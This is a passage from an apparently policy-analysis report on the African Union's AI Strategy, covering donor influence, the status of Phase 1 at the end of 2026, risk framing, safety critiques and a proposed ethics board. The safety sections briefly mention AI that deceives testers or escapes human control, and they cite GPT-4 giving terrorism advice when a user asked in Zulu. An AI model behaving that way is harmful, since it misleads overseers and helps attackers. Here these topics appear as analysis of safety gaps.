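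Political interest has grown since then. AI was a central topic when African leaders met in Nairobi in May 2026 for the Africa Forward Summit, as Ndege (2026) reports in *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure*. In June, African AI developers signed seven partnerships with Italian and European companies in Bologna, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Seven African-European AI Partnerships Signed in Bologna Under G7-Endorsed AI Hub*. Deals like these bring in skills and customers. They also fit the Strategy's plan for foreign partnerships much better than the hope it expresses that Africans will provide most of the money.

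### Donors, companies and the text

UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, is the outside body with the clearest role in the Strategy. In the May draft, the African Union (AU) thanked it for "Technical and Financial support". The final acknowledgments mention only technical support, and the AU has not publicly explained the change. The draft is good evidence that UNESCO paid for some of the work, but it does not specify the amount or what the money was for.

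Evidence that UNESCO affected the content has to come from the text. The strongest evidence is in the chapter on media and information literacy, where the African Union relies on a UNESCO policy brief, recommends a UNESCO course for officials and promises to finish an AU framework that UNESCO is helping to prepare. The draft already had a chapter on the subject, but its summary did not include media and information literacy among the action areas. By July it had become action area 7. UNESCO may have asked for this change, or AU officials may have wanted it because they were worried about disinformation.

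However, at least one edit removed a reference to an outside organization. The draft included an action to "collaborate with UNESCO" on regional forums, and the final version keeps the forums but drops the name. African governments are also members of UNESCO and joined in unanimously adopting its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Following that recommendation is therefore different from copying a law made in Brussels, because the AU's own members agreed to it.

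In the draft, the AU planned to measure progress partly with the Global Index on Responsible AI, a project of the Global Center on AI Governance, whose chief executive also contributed to the Strategy. This kind of influence is modest and common, because people recommend the tools they know.

For a national comparison, Onunwa and Shehu report that Zambia's government names the Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments and was founded by the former British prime minister, as a collaborator on its 2024 AI strategy. Suspicion of commercial influence is understandable, because the foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, has given the institute large sums. But "collaborator" could mean anything from commenting on a draft to writing it. Showing that the institute changed Zambia's policy would require comparing successive drafts or obtaining its advice to ministers.

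The same caution applies to Nigeria, where Google, Meta, Microsoft and two UN agencies provided the $3.5 million for the first steps of the country's AI strategy. Nigeria published the draft in the same year, so the companies had an interest in its contents and an opportunity to influence them, but this does not show that they did.

Outsiders can also influence African AI policy without funding it or helping to draft it. Okolo and colleagues, writing for the European think tank ECDPM, describe pressure on African AI and data policy from the reach of EU law, competition between the United States and China, and international AI safety summits. Turobov found only scattered references to the EU, the United States and China in AU documents, and thinks this helps the AU keep its diplomatic options open. The two findings are compatible, because the AU can avoid taking sides in its documents while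 its members buy American cloud services, borrow Chinese money and write laws that suit European trade.

### Phase 1 at the end of 2026

Turobov called the Strategy's near-term targets the decisive test of whether the AU could move from words to practice and gave 2025 as the delivery date, but Phase 1 runs to the end of 2026. The AU also set fewer firm deadlines than critics tend to assume. Of the six items below, only the advisory board has an explicit Phase 1 date.

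| Item | Date in the Strategy | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year implementation plan | None | Promised; no sign of publication |
| AI advisory board | 2025–2026 | Promised; creation unconfirmed |
| African AI readiness index | None | Promised; existence unconfirmed |
| Monitoring portal and dashboard | None | Promised; existence unconfirmed |
| Regional fund for responsible AI | None | Promised; no confirmed launch |
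| Two financing forums | 2025–2030 | Unconfirmed, but not overdue |

"Unconfirmed" means the AU may or may not have done the work. The implementation plan is the most worrying entry because the AU needed it at the start of a five-year programme, and almost two years have passed. The advisory board is separate from the Africa AI Council, which Smart Africa announced in 2025.

The Africa Declaration, signed in Kigali in April 2025, included a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, to be raised from public, private and philanthropic sources. There is no sign that the fund has opened or raised any capital. In November 2026 Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the African Development Bank, proposed another fund of $10 billion to anchor a wider $50 billion (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*). His proposal suggests that the Kigali fund is not lending, but does not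 prove that it has failed.

The more promising effort is the AI 10 Billion Initiative of the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme, which was moving from launch into delivery in October 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Initiative From Launch to Delivery*). The bank contributed to the Strategy and, unlike the AU Commission, has experience financing infrastructure. If the initiative pays for projects on the scale its name suggests, it could do much of what the AU wanted from a regional fund, though the bank and the UN would then have more say than the AU over what gets built.

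The lack of monitoring tools could cause problems sooner than the funding shortage. The AU is due to review the Strategy in 2027 and use the results to choose Phase 2's core projects. Without an index or a portal, the reviewers would have to rely on governments' reports on their own progress, and many governments have no monitoring system either.

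## Whether the Strategy deals with the risks of advanced AI

The Strategy's safety measures are a conference, an expert group, a research centre and an ethics board, which would cost little compared with data centres. Researchers judge these measures differently because they disagree about which dangers African governments should tackle first. Some worry most about advanced AI, which could help attackers or escape human control, while others worry about ordinary systems that already refuse people loans or mistranslate their languages.

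### Two lists of risks

The Strategy groups its main list of risks under four headings: environmental risks, system-level risks, structural risks and risks to African values. Besides electronic waste, bias and job losses, the list covers carbon emissions, privacy breaches, gender inequality, unequal access to AI and threats to intellectual property. The risks to African values include disinformation, election manipulation, unlawful surveillance, foreign influence through imported technology and the misuse of indigenous knowledge. Most of these problems were familiar by 2024, and none depends on AI becoming much more capable.

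A second list comes almost thirty pages later, in the chapter on safety and security. There the AU describes safe and secure systems as ones that "non-authorised and maleficent actors" cannot access, that have no data breaches, and whose operators quickly find and contain any breach that does happen. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, call this kind of protection AI security. They use "AI safety" more broadly, for preventing any unintended harm from AI, from technical failures to large-scale economic damage.

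The AU then takes its list of threats from a British government paper on generative AI. Digital threats include cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images. Political threats come from synthetic media that erode trust in government, and physical threats arise as AI enters critical infrastructure and military systems. The paper was an annex to a British discussion paper on frontier AI, so the drafters knew of the debate about the most capable systems. But the annex covered risks only up to 2025, the first year of the AU's plan.

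The Strategy's most specific passage on these risks is about war. The AU warns about autonomous weapons, and also that an AI system could wrongly predict a conflict and lead one side to raise its threat posture. Its rival would respond in kind, and each would keep reacting to the other.

The Strategy mentions "existential risks", which in this field usually means threats to humanity's survival, in a recommendation on diplomacy. The AU Commission is to lead Africa's participation in global debates on AI governance and "future planetary and existential risks of AI". The AU does not define the term, and none of the actions listed under the recommendation mentions it, so the Strategy gives diplomats no position to argue in those debates. The safety chapter does not discuss AI systems that deceive their testers, help someone make a biological weapon or act outside human control, all central concerns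 in research on advanced AI.

### What safety researchers find missing

In September 2024, Grace Chege wrote an early assessment of the Strategy for the ILINA Program, an African research group on AI safety. Its title includes the question "Concrete Safety Proposals or High-tech Hype?" Segun and colleagues cite Chege for the criticism that the Strategy puts little emphasis on technical safety measures, such as systems for detecting misinformation, even though the AU recognises the danger.

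Segun and colleagues otherwise call the Strategy "a big step forward" and welcome its attempt to define an African perspective on safety. Two of them, Rachel Adams and Ayantola Alayande, helped shape the Strategy, so their criticism is unlikely to come from hostility.

The criticism is largely right, though the Strategy does include some recognised safety tools. The African Union proposes prizes for people who find faults in AI systems, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its weaknesses. It also wants public registers that list the AI systems in use in each country, the incidents they cause and how to make a complaint. The larger gap is in technical standards, the subject of action area 11. None of the five actions in the safety chapter would produce a standard, and in the governance chapter the African Union asks only for "practical tools and standards" without naming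 any.

Enwereazu (2025), in *AI and Security in Africa*, looks at the Strategy from the point of view of security forces. Armed groups in Africa have begun to use AI for propaganda and video editing. Their use is still limited and experimental, but the tools are cheap and easy to get. Enwereazu finds no detailed counterterrorism measures in the Strategy, no practical guidance on using AI for defence, and little detail on how governments should make AI systems transparent. The registers partly address the last point. A public development plan is a poor place for operational detail on counterterrorism. Still, the AU could have given the task to its own counter-terrorism centre, whose staff contributed to the text, but no action in the safety chapter does so.

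Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) argue that advanced AI may harm Africa more than other regions in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, a brief for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. They wrote it for the Africa AI Council, which Smart Africa set up, so it criticises the Strategy only by implication. They reason that AI-enabled attacks may do the most harm to those least prepared for them, and that language models work better in English than in African languages. The models make more false claims in African languages, and users can more easily get harmful answers from them in languages with little training data. For example, GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when a user asked in Zulu.

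The false claims are the better evidence that Africans will suffer more, because they mislead the people who speak those languages. The weakness in Zulu endangers everyone, because an attacker anywhere can translate a request into Zulu. GPT-4, released in 2023, is also several generations old, so a finding about it may not hold for current models. The point about weak defences does not depend on either example. Segun and colleagues note that AI programming tools can find flaws in government websites that already have poor security, and those websites are exposed no matter where the developer trained the model.

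Wiaterek and colleagues want the Council to convene a working group of African experts immediately, and then create a permanent regional task force to check whether AI models in use meet its safety standards. They argue that national institutions would take too long to build, at a year or two. They also mention the possibility of human extinction, which most African policy documents leave out.

These criticisms come from a small group of people. Wiaterek and Abungu also co-wrote the African Agenda paper, and the Brookings brief acknowledges comments from Chege. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent assessments would be.

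### The case for putting present harms first

African states train no frontier models and have little influence over the companies that do, but they can stop their own welfare ministries from buying systems that give claimants no way to appeal. This is the practical reason to prioritize harms that are already happening.

*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) makes the fullest argument for it. Orembo, who works at the think tank Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving people or helping with a cyberattack. Deployment risks come from who uses it, on whom and under what institutions. Orembo accepts that model risks are legitimate concerns but writes that "the technologies already threatening livelihoods are far more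 ordinary". The examples include credit scores that shut out informal workers, digital identity schemes that citizens cannot refuse, and a machine translation that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides".

Orembo's strongest point is that a model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause harm in a country where the courts, the data protection authority and the press are too weak to catch mistakes or act on a developer's published safety report.

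Others share these priorities. The University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), a write-up of a public discussion, suggests that protecting workers, energy supplies and the environment should be as basic to AI regulation as anything else, and says the choice is about "which harms we centre in our regulatory imagination". *Priorities for Africa*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, lists dependence on foreign technology, harmful data extraction and exploitative work as the risks to which Africa is particularly vulnerable. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN call for written input for the Global Dialogue* asks for a separate theme on structural inequality, including market dominance, and for procedures to withdraw AI tools that fail to protect people's rights.

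The Strategy does much better by this standard. The four kinds of risk it covers are mostly deployment risks. The AU also recommends independent national institutions that can enforce standards and provide "redress and remedy", which Orembo's welfare claimants lack. Again, the weakness is that governments have to create those institutions themselves.

The two camps agree on more than their language suggests. Several people from the Global Center, which asked the UN to discuss inequality, also wrote the African Agenda paper on safety. That paper covers job losses and electronic waste at length, alongside terrorism and autonomous weapons. Orembo wants a regional safety institute under the AU, and wants Kenya to be able to test imported frontier systems. Segun and colleagues want an institute that tests African models and obtains enough compute to evaluate foreign ones. Both proposals include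 testing AI in African languages. The camps still disagree about how to divide a small staff between tasks such as checking medical translations and checking whether a model will help with a cyberattack. The Strategy does not rank its risks, so it offers no guidance on that choice.

### The AI Ethics Board

The Strategy proposes a regional, independent AI Ethics Board that would review applications from "AI research groups seeking to develop novel, large-scale AI systems" that could significantly affect African societies.

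The board would resemble the ethics committees that approve medical research. Researchers apply to those committees because a law, a university or a funder requires it, but the AU created no such requirement for AI. It also did not set a threshold for "large-scale", say whether companies count as research groups, or state that the board could stop a project.

The AU cannot impose a duty to apply, so each government would have to put one into national law. Another action in the Strategy could help, as the AU plans to develop "AI regulation and legislation models" for member states to adapt. This amounts to a promise of model laws, though with no date, so the objection that the AU committed itself to none is too strong.

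Models trained abroad are a harder problem, because a company in California or Hangzhou doesn't need the AU's permission to train one, and the training is over by the time Africans use it. The EU deals with this by making compliance with its rules for general-purpose models a condition of access to its market. No AU body controls access to an African market in that way, so a refusal from the board would be only advisory.

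The board might burden African developers most. A Nigerian team building a model for Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo could feel obliged to apply, while foreign companies with far larger models could ignore the board.

The board would have more influence if it reviewed how governments use AI. The AU wants standards for public purchases of AI systems. A health ministry, for example, could refuse to buy any system the board had not cleared. This would apply to foreign models without a treaty, though only in the public sector.

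### Capacity and the promised safety bodies

The first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries, found evidence of work on AI safety, accuracy and reliability in 11 of 41 African countries, or 26.8%, according to Segun and colleagues. Critics quote this figure more often than any other on African capacity. Africa also had the lowest average score of any region in this area.

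The standard was low, because a country counted if it had evidence of any one of three things: a government framework, a government action or work by a non-state group. Only Kenya had all three, and its evidence included a passage in a digital masterplan about the need for a future AI strategy that would ensure safety. The researchers found no such evidence for 30 countries.

The index's data run from November 2021 to November 2023, before the AU had written the Strategy. They are a useful baseline for measuring progress but cannot show whether the Strategy has worked. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) repeats the 26.8% figure in a sentence about gaps in national strategies and the AU's, so readers could easily mistake it for an assessment of the Strategy.

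The safety bodies are a more direct test of whether the Strategy deals with the risks of advanced AI. The table lists what the AU promised and the institute that several researchers have asked for.

| Body | Date in the Strategy | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group on AI, peace and security | None | AU has appointed an advisory group |
| Annual conference on AI safety and security | None | Unconfirmed |
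| Centre of excellence on AI safety and security | 2025–2026 | Unconfirmed |
| AI Ethics Board | None | Unconfirmed |
| African AI safety institute | Not in the Strategy | No sign of one; still a proposal in July 2026 |

The expert group is the clearest success. The AU Commission's chairperson, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, mentioned its establishment in a March 2025 speech, and it covers governance as well as peace and security. AU officials were already working on the subject. One of them, Alhaji Sarjoh Bah, raised the lack of rules on lethal autonomous weapons in April 2024, before ministers adopted the Strategy. The group also fills a gap in national policy, since Segun and colleagues found that very few African AI strategies deal with military use.

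The AU set no start date for the conference. In 2025 Segun and colleagues were still urging the AU to set up an annual forum, which they said was in line with the Strategy's promise. The forum they propose would have a mandate of at least ten years, publish a yearly report on incidents and risks, and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of African users.

*Towards tech self determination case 14* (2024) argues for a full institute that would focus on racial bias, the creative industries and social division. Kenya is the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes, but it had no institute of its own in July 2025, according to the University of Cape Town. Orembo reports that Kenya's communications regulator has since set up a sandbox, a scheme for supervising new AI applications.

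The centre of excellence would be quicker to create than an institute, because the AU would only have to designate an existing organisation. Wiaterek and colleagues name three African groups whose work a regional task force could build on: Action Lab Africa, the ILINA Program and the Wits MIND Institute. Any of them could start by testing imported models in African languages, which takes far less compute than training a model.
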